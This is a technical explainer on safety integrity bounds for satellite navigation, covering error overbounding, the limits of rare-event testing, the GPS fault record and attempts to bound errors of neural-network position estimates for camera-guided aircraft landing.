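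*F*ₒ(*x*) ≥ *F*ᴇ(*x*) for every negative *x*, and *F*ₒ(*x*) ≤ *F*ᴇ(*x*) for every positive *x*

On each side of zero, the overbound must give errors beyond any given size at least as much probability as the real distribution does. The Gaussian fails this test for the ±5 m instruments because half of their errors lie above +4 m, where it puts a probability of only about 3 in 100,000.

DeCleene's condition survives addition if the errors are independent and if both the real distributions and the overbounds are symmetric about zero with a single peak. The proof, which Trilles and colleagues set out in full, replaces one error at a time with its overbound. Take two errors, *X* and *Y*, and replace *Y* with its overbound *O*. The cumulative probability of the sum at a point *z* then changes by:

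∫₀^∞ [*f*(*z* + *t*) − *f*(*z* − *t*)] × [*F*ₒ(−*t*) − *F*ʏ(−*t*)] d*t*

Here *f* is the probability density of *X*. The second bracket is never negative, because *O* overbounds *Y*. The first bracket is never negative when *z* is negative, because *z* + *t* is then at least as close to zero as *z* − *t*, and a symmetric density with one peak at zero is at least as high at the closer point. Replacing *Y* with *O* can therefore only add probability to the lower tail of the sum and, by symmetry, to the upper tail.

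The single peak matters because, without it, overstating one measurement's error can make the total look safer. Suppose one instrument's error is always +5 m or −5 m and a second instrument has no error. If we assume that the second is also off by 5 m either way, the two errors cancel half of the time, and the calculated chance that their sum exceeds 4 m in either direction falls from 100% to 50%.

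The overbound is usually a Gaussian because a sum of independent Gaussian errors is also Gaussian. The receiver then only has to weight the variances and add them up.

### Biased and lopsided errors

Many real errors are neither symmetric nor centred on zero. Delays in the lower atmosphere and small distortions of a satellite's signal can push a range the same way for hours. Paired overbounding deals with this by placing the real cumulative curve between two others, at every value of *x*:

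*F*ʀ(*x*) ≤ *F*ᴇ(*x*) ≤ *F*ʟ(*x*)

The two curves are normally Gaussians with the same standard deviation, one shifted left by a bias *b* and the other right by the same amount. Trilles and colleagues prove that paired bounds on independent errors add up to a paired bound on their sum, whatever the shape of the error distributions. The two curves must be mirror images because the same ranging error can move the position estimate up or down, depending on where the satellite is.

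Each bias enters the protection level at full size because the biases might all point in the worst direction. Random errors partly cancel when a receiver averages them. If each of the four instruments could have a bias of up to 0.3 m, the bound on their mean grows by 0.3 m, and it would grow by the same amount with forty instruments.

Gaussian pairs are also hard to fit in practice, because the right-hand curve must stay below the real one everywhere, including the far left. A Gaussian wide enough to cover the real right tail often has too much probability on the far left to meet this condition. Juan Blanch, Todd Walter and Per Enge of Stanford published a two-step method in 2019 that avoids this problem. The first step finds a symmetric, single-peaked distribution that bounds the data after a shift. This distribution does not have to be Gaussian, so it can follow the data closely. The second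 step finds the narrowest Gaussian that overbounds this intermediate distribution in DeCleene's sense. The paired theorem covers the first step and DeCleene's theorem covers the second, so the bound given by the final Gaussian and its bias also holds when errors are added.

### How much depends on the tails

All these methods require knowing the real distribution out to very rare errors. Trilles and colleagues note that a large sample describes the middle of a distribution well, but that the tail is always unknown beyond some point.

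The Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails than a Gaussian, is an example of what could be there undetected. The table gives the distance from zero, in standard deviations, that an error exceeds with a given probability.

| Probability of a larger error | Gaussian | Student-t, 4 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.58 | 3.26 |
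| 1 in 1,000 | 3.29 | 6.09 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.42 | 19.6 |
| 1 in 10 million | 5.33 | 62 |

The two bounds are almost identical at 95%, so either would pass a test of 95% intervals. At 1 in 10 million, one is nearly twelve times as wide as the other.

A hundred past errors would probably not distinguish a Gaussian from the Student-t, because the expected number beyond 3.29 standard deviations is 0.1 for the Gaussian and about one for the Student-t. A thousand errors usually would, since the expected numbers are then about one and ten. But a distribution can also match the Gaussian out to four standard deviations and have heavier tails only beyond that. If one error in 100,000 comes from a much wider distribution, a sample of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing no such errors.

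With Gaussian noise, the fault-free bound on the mean of the four instruments was 2.7 m. If each instrument's noise has the same standard deviation of 1 m but follows the Student-t distribution, the bound is about 22 m. Averaging helps less in this case because one very large error can make the mean badly wrong even when the other three instruments are accurate.

No Gaussian can overbound the Student-t completely, because a Gaussian tail eventually shrinks faster. Trilles and colleagues describe the usual compromise, which requires the overbound only out to a point somewhat rarer than the permitted risk. For the four instruments, that point would be about 1 in 40 million each. A Gaussian that covers the Student-t errors that far needs a standard deviation of almost 16 m, which makes the bound on the mean about 42 m. That bound is safe at the chosen risk but nearly twice the 22 m that the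 Student-t errors would justify.

Advanced RAIM (ARAIM) has a version of this problem. In simulations in *High-Availability Integrity Monitoring for Multi-Constellation GNSS Navigation with Non-Gaussian Errors* (2025), the standard algorithm produced vertical protection levels above 60 m with GPS and Galileo together, because the heavy tails of Galileo's ranging errors forced the Gaussian overbound to be very wide. The paper's alternative, jackknife ARAIM, compares each measurement with the value predicted from the others and uses non-Gaussian error models directly. It kept the vertical protection level below 40 m, and more than 92% of operations were normal with the 35 m alert limit.

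A better description of the tail can thus keep a service available when a cruder one would rule it out. But 92% is well below the Technical Subgroup's 99.5% availability benchmark for LPV-200. The method also needs a trustworthy model of the heavy tail, which is harder to obtain than a wide Gaussian.

The FAA's *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring Performance Analysis Report* (2025) uses monitoring data from April to June 2023 to find the narrowest Gaussian that bounds each satellite's errors. Each GPS satellite broadcasts an accuracy figure, usually 2.4 m, which the error model uses as its standard deviation. Even for the worst satellite, the bounding Gaussian's standard deviation was only 0.487 times the broadcast figure, so the model's was about twice as large as needed. However, the comparison ignored tail probabilities below about 1 in 10,000, so it does not show whether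 the model bounds errors at the one-in-10-million level.

The FAA also checked whether errors were correlated between satellites. It divided each range error by the broadcast accuracy figure and added up the squares at 200 locations. Strong correlation would have made large totals more common than under the chi-squared distribution for independent errors. The totals stayed well within that distribution.

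### How many trials a rare-event figure needs

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *n* trials produce no failure, an engineer can rule out, with 95% confidence, every value of *p* that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The limit is where (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and for small *p* this gives:

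*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

A hundred trials without a failure support a claim of at most 3 failures in 100. A claim of 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million trials without a failure, or about 47 million if one fails. The trials must also resemble real use. To certify a database-deleting agent this way, an engineer would need 30 million separate deletions, on a representative range of databases, without a mistaken deletion. Rerunning a smaller set of cases would not count.

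Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made the classic case against such figures in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Flight-control software may have to fail less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies in parallel would still take more than a century. Butler and Finelli also considered fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the falling failure rate, but this too would need infeasibly long tests.

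One form of redundancy is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and have the system follow the majority. The small failure probabilities then multiply only if the versions fail independently. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 such versions on a million inputs and found that they failed together much more often than independence would predict. A short test can't measure this dependence, because joint failures are too rare to observe.

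Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). In their analysis, an assessor starts with some belief about the unknown failure rate and updates it using the test results. An assessor who starts with almost no information and sees the system run for *t* hours without failing should give it a *t*/(*t* + *s*) chance of surviving another *s* hours, which is only 50% when *s* equals *t*. Strong confidence that a system will run for a very long time without failing therefore requires either an even longer test or strong evidence before the test begins. Littlewood and Strigini examined possible sources of that evidence, including the quality of the development process, experience with similar products and formal proofs, and considered them all useful but too weak to justify figures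 like 1 in a billion.

These arguments are sound for testing a whole system. The best reply is that engineers rarely have to rely on such tests alone.

Advanced RAIM splits its risk into parts that are easier to check. In the example with four instruments, the risk from faults was 4 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.00245, or about 1 in 10 million. Nobody has to observe that product directly. About 300,000 satellite-hours without a fault would support a rate of 1 in 100,000 per hour, and a constellation of 30 satellites accumulates that many in 14 months. The factor of 0.00245 comes from a point only 2.8 standard deviations out, where data are plentiful. But the fault-free term still depends on errors six standard deviations out, and multiplying the parts assumes that a fault in one instrument does not make errors in the others more likely, which is open to the same objection that Butler and Finelli raised against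 redundant software.

Understanding the mechanism behind the errors can also help. Engineers have studied atomic clocks for decades and can often explain why a clock's error grows slowly or why its size has a limit. If nobody understands a mechanism, no number of successful trials would give the same information.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues set out in 2011, is a way to combine such knowledge with testing. Littlewood was one of them. The assessor commits only to a partial belief, for example 90% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100 million. The method then fills in everything else in the least favourable way. If *θ* is the initial confidence, *ε* the probability it refers to and *p* the target, the confidence in the target after *n* trials without failure is at least:

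*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

With *θ* = 0.9 and *ε* = 10⁻⁸, about 8.3 million trials are enough for 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1 in 10 million. If *θ* is only 0.5, it takes 33 million, slightly more than the 3/*n* rule requires. The saving depends on the initial confidence *θ*, so someone has to justify the 90% with evidence about the design.

### What counts as a satellite fault

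Counting faults requires an agreed definition of a fault. Nobody can tell from a single error whether it came from the nominal Gaussian, so Walter and colleagues use a fixed threshold. A satellite is in a fault state when its ranging error, at the worst-placed user's location, exceeds a stated multiple of its accuracy figure. GPS uses a multiple of 4.42, so the usual accuracy figure of 2.4 m gives a threshold of 10.6 m.

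A Gaussian error exceeds 4.42 standard deviations about once in 100,000 cases, which is also the probability that the GPS operator allows for a satellite fault. The overbound therefore needs to hold only up to 4.42 standard deviations, and the assumed fault probability covers larger errors. Aviation engineers need to know how often errors exceed this threshold, but not the exact shape of each satellite's error distribution beyond it.

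The fault rate and the fault prior have different units. The rate is the probability per hour that a healthy satellite becomes faulty, while the prior is the probability that it is faulty at a given moment. The two are related by:

prior = fault rate × average duration of a fault

The published GPS performance standard commits the operator to at most 1 fault in 100,000 hours for each satellite and to an average warning delay of at most an hour. The prior probability that a given satellite is faulty is therefore also 1 in 100,000. The operator also commits that two or more satellites will be faulty from a common cause, with no timely alert, for at most 1 part in 100 million of the time. For Galileo, the FAA lists looser commitments of 3 in 100,000 per hour for a single satellite and 2 in 10,000 for a common cause. The common-cause figure is 20,000 times the GPS one.

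Operators base these numbers on more than test statistics. *An Analysis of Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Performance for 2024* (Stein, Finn and colleagues, 2025) explains that the GPS commitments reflect the operators' procedures, with some technical and operational margin. The aviation authorities then monitor the satellites. Under the scheme Walter and colleagues propose, the authorities may raise a fault rate if the record is bad or too short, but may not lower it below the operator's figure.

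### The fault record since 2008

The FAA lists seven GPS faults between January 2008 and June 2023. Stein and colleagues add one on the basic civil signal in 2024.

| Date | Cause | Time above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June 2009 | Clock jumped by 20 m | 40 minutes |
| 5 November 2009 | Clock drifted | 17 minutes |
| 22 February 2010 | Clock drifted | 7 minutes |
| 25 April 2010 | New orbit data were wrong by 40 m | 15 minutes |
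| 17 June 2012 | New orbit data were wrong by 1,700 m | 26 minutes |
| 2 October 2022 | Clock drifted | 70 minutes |
| 25 January 2023 | New data introduced a 27 m clock jump | 180 minutes |
| 25 May 2024 | Clock drifted, with errors up to 40 m | 34.5 minutes |

The satellites were marked healthy when these errors passed the threshold. In the 1,700 m case, the satellite was still broadcasting an accuracy figure of 2.4 m.

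Thirty satellites over fifteen and a half years make about 4.1 million satellite-hours. Seven faults in that time give a rate of 1.7 in a million per hour, and the 95% upper bound is only about 3.2 in a million. The commitment of 1 in 100,000 looks safe by this measure.

The rate has not been steady. Five of the seven faults occurred within three years, none occurred in the next ten, and then two came less than four months apart. An analyst in 2021 who relied on the previous nine quiet years would have underestimated the rate. The FAA favours a more cautious method, which averages over a sliding 48-month window and takes the highest value. The worst window contains five faults, or about 4.8 per million satellite-hours. That is nearly three times the long-run average but still about half the commitment.

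The FAA gives the average duration of all seven faults as 29.17 minutes, but this is the average of the first six. The seven durations in its list average about 51 minutes, which still meets the one-hour commitment, but by a much smaller margin.

In 2024 the combination of GPS's basic civil signal with a newer one, called L2C, missed its commitments. It had four faults in 209,271 satellite-hours, or 19 per million hours, while the basic signal alone had one in 270,313, or 3.7 per million. The four faults also lasted long enough in total to exceed the limit on the fraction of time a signal may be faulty.

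Part of the reason is that the newer signal carries tighter accuracy figures, which lower the threshold at which an error counts as a fault. On 1 November 2024, a clock problem caused an error of up to 3.8 m on one satellite. This was a fault for users of the newer message, whose threshold was about 3 m, but not for users of the old one, whose threshold was at least 10.6 m. In general, if a system's stated accuracy is tightened, more of its errors will count as faults unless the errors also shrink.

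Four faults are also weak evidence that the underlying rate is too high. If the rate were exactly 1 in 100,000 per hour, four or more faults would occur by chance in about 16% of years with that many satellite-hours. Two of the four came from the same satellite's clock within two days, which makes the count even weaker evidence.

### Why a good service record is not enough

Even the clean record of WAAS since August 2000 is too short to prove that its integrity risk is within the permitted 2 in 10 million. One receiver recording from then until the end of 2025 would have covered about 5.3 million windows of 150 seconds, the length of an approach. Even if every window were an independent trial, the 3/*n* rule would bound the risk only at about 6 in 10 million, three times the limit. The FAA reports on 41 sites, but they share the same satellites and often the same disturbance in the upper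 atmosphere, so together they provide less than 41 times the evidence of one site.

The Stanford diagram also shows how close errors came to their bounds, which the count does not. Between October and December 2025, horizontal errors came slightly closer to their bounds than vertical errors did. In the FAA's data, the smallest ratio of protection level to largest error was 2.968, at Puerto Vallarta in Mexico. During the same quarter, WAAS broadcast between one and two alerts a day about individual satellites whose errors its current figures no longer bounded. The clean record is partly the result of these alerts, so it is weak evidence of how the satellites would perform without them.

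The record provides much weaker evidence about common-mode faults. The FAA's list contains none for GPS, but because the whole constellation counts as one trial, fifteen and a half years provides only about 136,000 hours of observation. If such faults last about an hour, the 3/*n* rule puts their probability at no more than 2.2 in 100,000. The commitment is more than 2,000 times stricter, and confirming it by observation alone would take about 300 million hours, or 34,000 years.

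A prior of 2.2 in 100,000 would be more than 200 times the total allowed risk of 1 in 10 million, so a vertical service that does not monitor for GPS-wide faults relies on a number that observation cannot confirm.

In aviation, whether a good service history is enough evidence of safety depends on how severe a failure would be. Misleading information during horizontal navigation counts as a "major" failure, for which the FAA accepts an argument from similarity, where a new system relies on the satisfactory service history of a similar one. Receivers have used GPS for horizontal guidance for over twenty years on the assumption that constellation-wide faults never happen, so Walter and colleagues accept a prior probability of zero for these faults in that use. They do not accept it at first for other constellations, which lack this history. Misleading information on a precision approach is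 "hazardous", and there the FAA requires a detailed safety analysis. A prior of zero is therefore unacceptable for vertical guidance with any constellation, including GPS.

Such an analysis consists largely of arguments that specialists can inspect. Walter and colleagues try to find the hidden assumptions in a safety case, write each one down as an assertion and list the reasons for it, so that others can challenge it when new evidence appears. One assertion is that they can neglect the undetectable fault in which wrong values for the Earth's rotation shift GPS and Galileo together. Each operator has a separate body to compute and distribute the values, and the true values change very slowly, so a large mistake should stand out. The operators also do not update all satellites at once, and a receiver can detect most cases in which only some satellites have the wrong data. If every satellite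 does receive the wrong data, the error affects only the horizontal position. These reasons do not provide a measured probability, but other specialists can dispute each of them more easily than a figure given without reasons.

Stability is the one assumption a monitor can sometimes test while the service is running. WAAS includes an extreme storm detector that checks for upper-atmosphere conditions its error model doesn't cover. In January 2026, a disturbance caused a loss of precision approach service in the contiguous United States and Alaska from the 19th into the 21st. The detector tripped on the 21st, and Lawrence reported an extended loss of vertical guidance across the whole WAAS service area. Approaches without vertical guidance continued as normal.

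## What happened when the method was applied to neural networks that estimate position?

An aircraft or a car can use a camera to find its position where satellite signals are weak, jammed or reflected off buildings. In many recent systems, a neural network compares the image with a map or picks out landmarks with known locations. *Integrity of Visual Navigation* (2022), a review by Zhu, Meurer and Günther, notes that a lack of integrity protection has limited the use of cameras in safety-critical work.

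Networks that estimate position are the easiest learned systems to try aviation's bound on, because the belief is a position and its error is a distance in metres. The alert limit and the protection level therefore keep their usual meanings. If a method fails on these networks, it is unlikely to work for a belief about a database.

### A network that predicts its own error

Gupta and Gao (2021), in *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization*, trained a network to predict the error in a car's estimated position. Software used a three-dimensional laser map of the streets to draw the depth picture that a camera at the estimated position would record. The network compared this picture with a photograph taken from the car and output the likely position error and a covariance describing how uncertain that error was in each direction.

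A network can be badly wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is small, so the method runs it from 24 slightly different starting positions for each photograph. Suppose one starting position is 0.5 m to the left of the estimate, and the network places the car 0.8 m to the right of that start. The car should then be 0.3 m to the right of the estimate. The 24 results should agree if the network is working well and scatter if it is not. The method gives less weight to results far from the median and combines them all into one probability distribution. The protection level is the distance that the error should exceed only 1% of the time.

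The data came from KITTI, a set of recordings from a car driven around Karlsruhe, Germany. The network trained on six drives, and the test used 4,441 moments from a seventh.

| Direction | Alert limit | Bound failed, using the covariance alone | Bound failed, using all 24 answers | Average gap between bound and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways | 0.85 m | 5% | 1% | 0.49 m |
| Along the road | 1.50 m | 5% | 1% | 0.77 m |
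| Vertical | 1.47 m | 2–3% | Under 1% | 0.38 m |

The last column is for the full method and counts only moments when the bound held and was below the alert limit. The network's own covariance was overconfident, since bounds based on it failed up to five times as often as intended. Running the network from several positions corrected this and made the bounds only slightly wider. (The paper also gives false-alarm rates, but its formula mixes false and true alarms in a way that makes them hard to compare with a continuity requirement.)

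A failure rate of 1% is 50,000 times the integrity risk allowed on an LPV-200 approach. The test was also easy. Gupta and Gao created the position errors by moving the estimate up to 2 m from the true position, so the test never included an estimate that put the car on the wrong street. They built the map from laser scans recorded on the same drives as the photographs, so it was never out of date.

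The 24 answers resemble the partial solutions that a satellite receiver compares. Each partial solution leaves out a satellite and so removes any fault in that satellite's signal. The 24 answers come from different starting positions, but they all depend on the same network, photograph and map. If one of these is wrong in a way that affects every answer equally, the answers will agree on a wrong position. The method also has no list of possible faults or their prior probabilities, so its output is closer to a well-made 99% interval than to an aviation protection level.

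### Runway corners in place of satellites

A landing system from Stanford and Airbus is closer to the satellite method, because its network does not estimate the position directly. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a network to find the four corners of a runway in a photograph. Engineers call such landmarks keypoints. The true locations of the corners are on record, so geometry can then give the camera's position and orientation, together called its pose.

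Each corner has a horizontal and a vertical pixel coordinate, so four corners give eight measurements. The pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation. That leaves two spare measurements for checking, much as extra satellites let a receiver check its position.

For each corner, the network scores every cell of a coarse grid laid over the image. It converts the scores to probabilities and predicts the corner's position as the probability-weighted average of the cell locations, which can fall between cells. A separate output gives each coordinate's standard deviation, whose square is the variance.

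Nobody can label a photograph with the correct standard deviation, so the network has to learn it from its own errors. Training uses a penalty based on the Gaussian distribution. For one coordinate with error *e* and stated standard deviation *σ*, the usual form is:

penalty = *e*² / 2*σ*² + ln *σ*

If the error is 2 pixels, the penalty is 2.0 for a stated *σ* of 1 pixel, 1.2 for 2 pixels and 1.5 for 4 pixels. The penalty is lowest when the stated *σ* equals the error. By training on many similar images, the network therefore learns to state its typical error on images of that kind. It learns nothing this way about kinds of image missing from the training set.

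The images came from LARD, a public collection of runway photographs with 10,093 training images and 1,261 validation images. The average error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, depending on which standard network Valentin and colleagues used as the base. To measure calibration, they counted how often the true coordinate fell below each predicted percentile. It should fall below the 10th percentile 10% of the time, for example. The predictions came close to this but were slightly overconfident. Valentin and colleagues suggested widening every standard deviation by about 20% for safety-critical use.

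In the example with four instruments, a 20% error raised the integrity risk about eightfold, even though a correction of that size looks small on a calibration plot.

The system checks for faults with the residual test from satellite navigation. Here the residuals are the gaps between the four predicted corners and where the best-fitting pose would put them. The network's own standard deviations serve as the expected noise. The system adds up the residuals and rejects the image if their total, measured against that noise, is too large.

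On ordinary images, the totals closely followed the expected chi-squared distribution. Valentin and colleagues then simulated a common mistake, in which the network places the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No possible camera position fits both the runway's known length and the misplaced far end, so the totals were much larger and clearly separate from those for ordinary images. The test can therefore catch a large error of one type, but this experiment didn't measure how often it misses faults of different types and sizes, which must be known to set a protection level.

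The test also becomes less sensitive as errors in different corners become more correlated. For example, if the network placed all four corners 5 pixels too far left, they would match the view from an aircraft pointing slightly further right. The residuals would barely change, and the system would accept a wrong orientation. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that a fault with perfectly correlated errors would be impossible to detect.

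### A protection level for the landing camera

The residual test can reject an image, but it doesn't say how wrong the pose could be after an image passes. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, derived that bound. They used the linear model from satellite navigation, with a matrix that gives the number of pixels each keypoint moves when the aircraft moves by a metre or turns by a degree. For each direction of movement or rotation, the protection level has two parts:

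*PL* = *gλ* + *kσ*

The term *kσ* covers ordinary noise, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the pose in that direction. The term *gλ* covers a fault the test might miss. *λ* measures how much inconsistency a fault can leave in the residuals and still have the permitted chance of going undetected. The slope *g* converts that inconsistency into metres or degrees of error. Some faults move the estimate a long way but leave little inconsistency, so the algorithm finds the worst direction for each possible fault and uses the largest slope.

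Bruvik and colleagues allowed an integrity risk of 1 in 100,000, fifty times the LPV-200 figure, and assigned half of it to ordinary noise, which makes *k* about 4.56. The other half, 5 in a million, covers faults. They assumed that each of the four corners is faulty with probability 1 in 10,000, or 4 in 10,000 in total, so the test is allowed to miss about one fault in 80. Combined with a false-alarm probability of 1 in 100,000, this makes *λ* about 7.

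The experiment tested the formula on a simulated runway 3 km long and 50 m wide, without using photographs or a neural network. A program calculated where the keypoints should appear and added independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 pixel. The results therefore show how large the bound would be if the assumptions were true, but not whether a real network's errors would stay within it.

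| Keypoints | Orientation | Distance to runway | Along-track bound | Other position bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Estimated from the image | 2 km | Over 700 m | 24–52 m |
| 4 | Supplied by another instrument | 2 km | Under 140 m | About 2.5 m sideways, 6 m vertically |
| 4 | Estimated from the image | 1 km | Over 400 m | – |
| 20 | Estimated from the image | 1 km | About 32 m | – |
| 30 | Estimated from the image | 1 km | Under 26 m | – |

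One pixel covers only about 14 cm at a distance of 1 km, so a bound of more than 400 m is surprisingly large. The main reason is that when an aircraft flies straight towards a runway, moving forward and tilting the nose shift the runway's corners in almost the same way. The image alone therefore hardly distinguishes the two movements. Four corners also leave only two spare measurements for detecting a fault.

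Extra keypoints along the runway edges help with both problems. The bound falls steeply at first, but between twenty and thirty keypoints it shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. It is also proportional to the pixel noise, so halving the noise would halve the bound.

Supplying the orientation from another instrument reduces the position bounds about tenfold, because the software no longer has to separate tilt from movement. But the calculation treats the supplied orientation as exact. An error of 0.2° in the aircraft's pitch would shift the apparent height by roughly 7 m at 2 km, more than the vertical bound of 6 m. A complete protection level would have to include the other instrument's errors and faults.

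The linear model is also less safe for a camera than for a satellite receiver. GPS satellites are about 20,000 km away, so a position error of 400 m hardly changes their directions. For an aircraft 1 km from the runway, the same error changes the view so much that the relation between pixels and position is no longer close to linear. *Multi-sensor Navigation and Integrity for UAVs*, a web page from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes a related problem. The software may settle on a wrong pose that is far from the best one but fits the image almost as well, so its residuals would look normal. DLR is developing a separate mathematical check that the software has found the best fit. A landing system would need this check in addition to the residual test.

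### The missing fault statistics

The algebra used for satellites needed almost no change for keypoints, but its numerical inputs could not be carried over. Bruvik and colleagues state that monitoring data support a calibrated fault model for satellites, and that neural keypoints have no such model. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is therefore an assumption, as is the independence of faults in different keypoints. They leave measuring fault rates to future work.

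With four corners, the method can monitor only one faulty corner at a time, because if two are wrong, the other two provide only four measurements for six unknowns. The algorithm therefore subtracts the probability of multiple faults from the risk budget. Under the assumed prior, this probability is about 6 in 100 million, less than 1% of the budget of 1 in 100,000.

If the real prior were 1 in 1,000, multiple faults would use up 60% of the budget, but the protection level would rise by no more than 15%. At about 1.3 in 1,000, multiple faults would use up the whole budget, and no finite bound would exist. With the LPV-200 budget of 2 in 10 million, this would happen at a prior of about 1.8 in 10,000, less than twice the assumed figure.

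The available images are too few to settle the matter. LARD's 1,261 validation images contain 5,044 corners. Even if a network made no gross mistake on any corner and the corners were independent trials, the 3/*n* rule would only put the prior below about 6 in 10,000.

The assumption that faults are independent is harder to defend than the size of the prior. In the 184 m example, the network misplaced the far end of the runway, which moved two corners together. The captions in that study describe this as a common failure mode, but with four corners, the 2026 bound leaves such multiple faults unmonitored. If this failure happened once in 100,000 images, it would use up the whole risk budget.

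Engineers could repair this gap by adding a misplaced runway end to the list of faults as a separate hypothesis with its own prior. This fault shifts both corners by the same unknown distance along the runway, so it adds one unknown instead of four, and two spare measurements are enough to monitor one unknown. But this works only for mistakes that engineers have anticipated, and they would still have to measure how often each one occurs.

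More keypoints do not solve the problem by themselves, because one network finds them all in one image. If it mistakes a taxiway line for the runway edge, every keypoint along that edge will be wrong. Correlated noise has a smaller but similar effect. In an average of thirty readings, a correlation of 0.1 between them nearly doubles the standard deviation compared with independent readings. The bound of 26 m with thirty keypoints therefore depends heavily on the keypoint errors being independent, which nobody has shown for a real network.

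The record of true locations can be wrong too. This happened in March 2021, when the Swiss company Daedalean tested a landing guidance system in Florida as part of a joint project with the FAA. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) reports two flights with eighteen approaches. The system generally performed well, but incorrect data in its runway database made its guidance slightly inaccurate during the second flight.

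Such an error can be a common-mode fault, like the shared reference scale in the example with four instruments. If a database overstated both the length and the width of a runway by 10%, an aircraft 1 km from the runway would appear to be 1.1 km away and 10% higher than it was, and the corners would still fit the image perfectly. More keypoints from the same database would not reveal the mistake if the database overstated every distance between them by the same percentage.

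### How close to Gaussian the errors are

The noise model has better support than the fault priors, because every labelled image provides information about ordinary errors. Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026), in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, added uncertainty estimates to networks already trained to find keypoints. The added part predicts how far and in which direction each keypoint may be off, and how the horizontal and vertical errors are related. The original predictions stay the same, which is useful if engineers have already tested or certified the network.

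The researchers first used COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs. The keypoints in it are human joints and facial features. They adjusted the stated uncertainties on one set of images and checked them on another. For one of the larger networks, they compared the stated coverage with the actual coverage at levels up to 99%. The average difference was 6.0 percentage points with a Gaussian distribution and 0.2 with the heavier-tailed Student-t distribution.

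The training method may explain the heavy tails. The usual training score for these networks rewards predictions close to the target but barely distinguishes between a bad prediction and a terrible one. Training therefore does little to correct the largest errors, which matter most for a protection level.

Some of the large errors also occurred in groups. The networks often confused a person's left and right legs, which misplaced knees and ankles together. This is direct evidence that keypoint faults can have a shared cause, although it comes from keypoints on people rather than on runways.

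For aircraft landing, Klushyn and colleagues used an internal Airbus collection of runway images, where the Gaussian distribution fitted much better. Runways have simple, rigid shapes and fewer hidden parts, so there is less room for large mistakes. But the calibration became worse when the software converted the pixel uncertainties into an uncertainty about the aircraft's position, which shows that a good error model for the measurements does not guarantee a good one for the position. Klushyn and colleagues attribute the worse calibration to the linear approximation, especially at long range, and to small errors in the camera's own calibration.

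The Daedalean study similarly found that errors divided by the stated uncertainty were approximately Gaussian, with most deviations in the extreme quantiles. Balduzzi and colleagues also derived a mathematical guarantee about performance on new images. It limits the average error and assumes Gaussian errors, but a protection level depends on the tail of the error distribution, where that assumption was weakest.

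These studies fitted distributions to the errors as closely as they could, but none built an overbound of the kind that satellite navigation uses. Engineers could apply the overbounding methods to keypoint errors if they had enough labelled images. At a probability of 1 in 10 million, they would face the same shortage of tail data as satellite engineers, with a much shorter record.

### Bounds that use sets

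Bruvik and colleagues describe several examples of another approach, which works with sets instead of assuming Gaussian noise. Heng Yang and Marco Pavone used conformal prediction, which sizes a region around each keypoint from errors on past labelled cases, and then worked out which poses were consistent with all the regions. Ulices Santa Cruz and Yasser Shoukry, and separately Xusheng Luo and colleagues, used formal verification, which tries to prove that a network's output will stay within certain limits for every input in a defined set.

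A proof of this kind can cover rare inputs that tests would probably miss, and for those inputs it is stronger evidence than a clean test record. But engineers must first describe the possible images mathematically. A proof for every viewing angle in clear weather would not cover a wet runway or a dirty lens unless the description included them. Valentin and colleagues caution that formal methods often need strong assumptions and are difficult to scale to complex problems.

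Bruvik and colleagues note that these methods do not list faults, divide a risk budget among them or compare the result with an alert limit. The sets could still replace the Gaussian term in a protection level, since a guaranteed limit on ordinary keypoint errors would serve the same purpose. But the designer would need a probability for images outside the set the proof covers.

### Fog and unfamiliar runways

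Klushyn and colleagues tested the network on a landing in fog at Charlotte Douglas International Airport, which was outside the conditions of the training data. The network failed in several frames, and its uncertainty estimates did not consistently increase in those frames. They conclude that uncertainty learned from familiar images does not account for unfamiliar ones, and warn that a navigation system that relied on these estimates would give too much weight to bad measurements.

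The protection level is proportional to the standard deviation that the network outputs, so it will not grow if the network makes larger errors in fog but outputs the same standard deviation. The residual test may still reject the image if the corners are inconsistent with each other, but it can't detect errors that fit another pose.

Runways missing from the training data caused a milder problem in the Daedalean study. They accounted for most of a small bias in the errors on the validation images. Averaging more images of the same runway does not reduce this kind of bias. Balduzzi and colleagues also checked how well their data covered the positions from which an aircraft might see a runway. They divided the range of positions into 1,000 boxes and found images in about 700. The empty boxes were positions that are dangerous to fly, such as close to the runway at a large sideways angle. A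 landing system would need its protection level in those situations, but the data to support one are hardest to collect there.

In the same study, Balduzzi and colleagues rated the severity of undetected wrong guidance. They rated it "major" when a pilot is looking out of the window in daylight, because the pilot should notice and correct the approach, but "catastrophic" for a fully autonomous landing, because the aircraft could fly into the ground. They called for an independent monitor that compares the guidance with other sensors.

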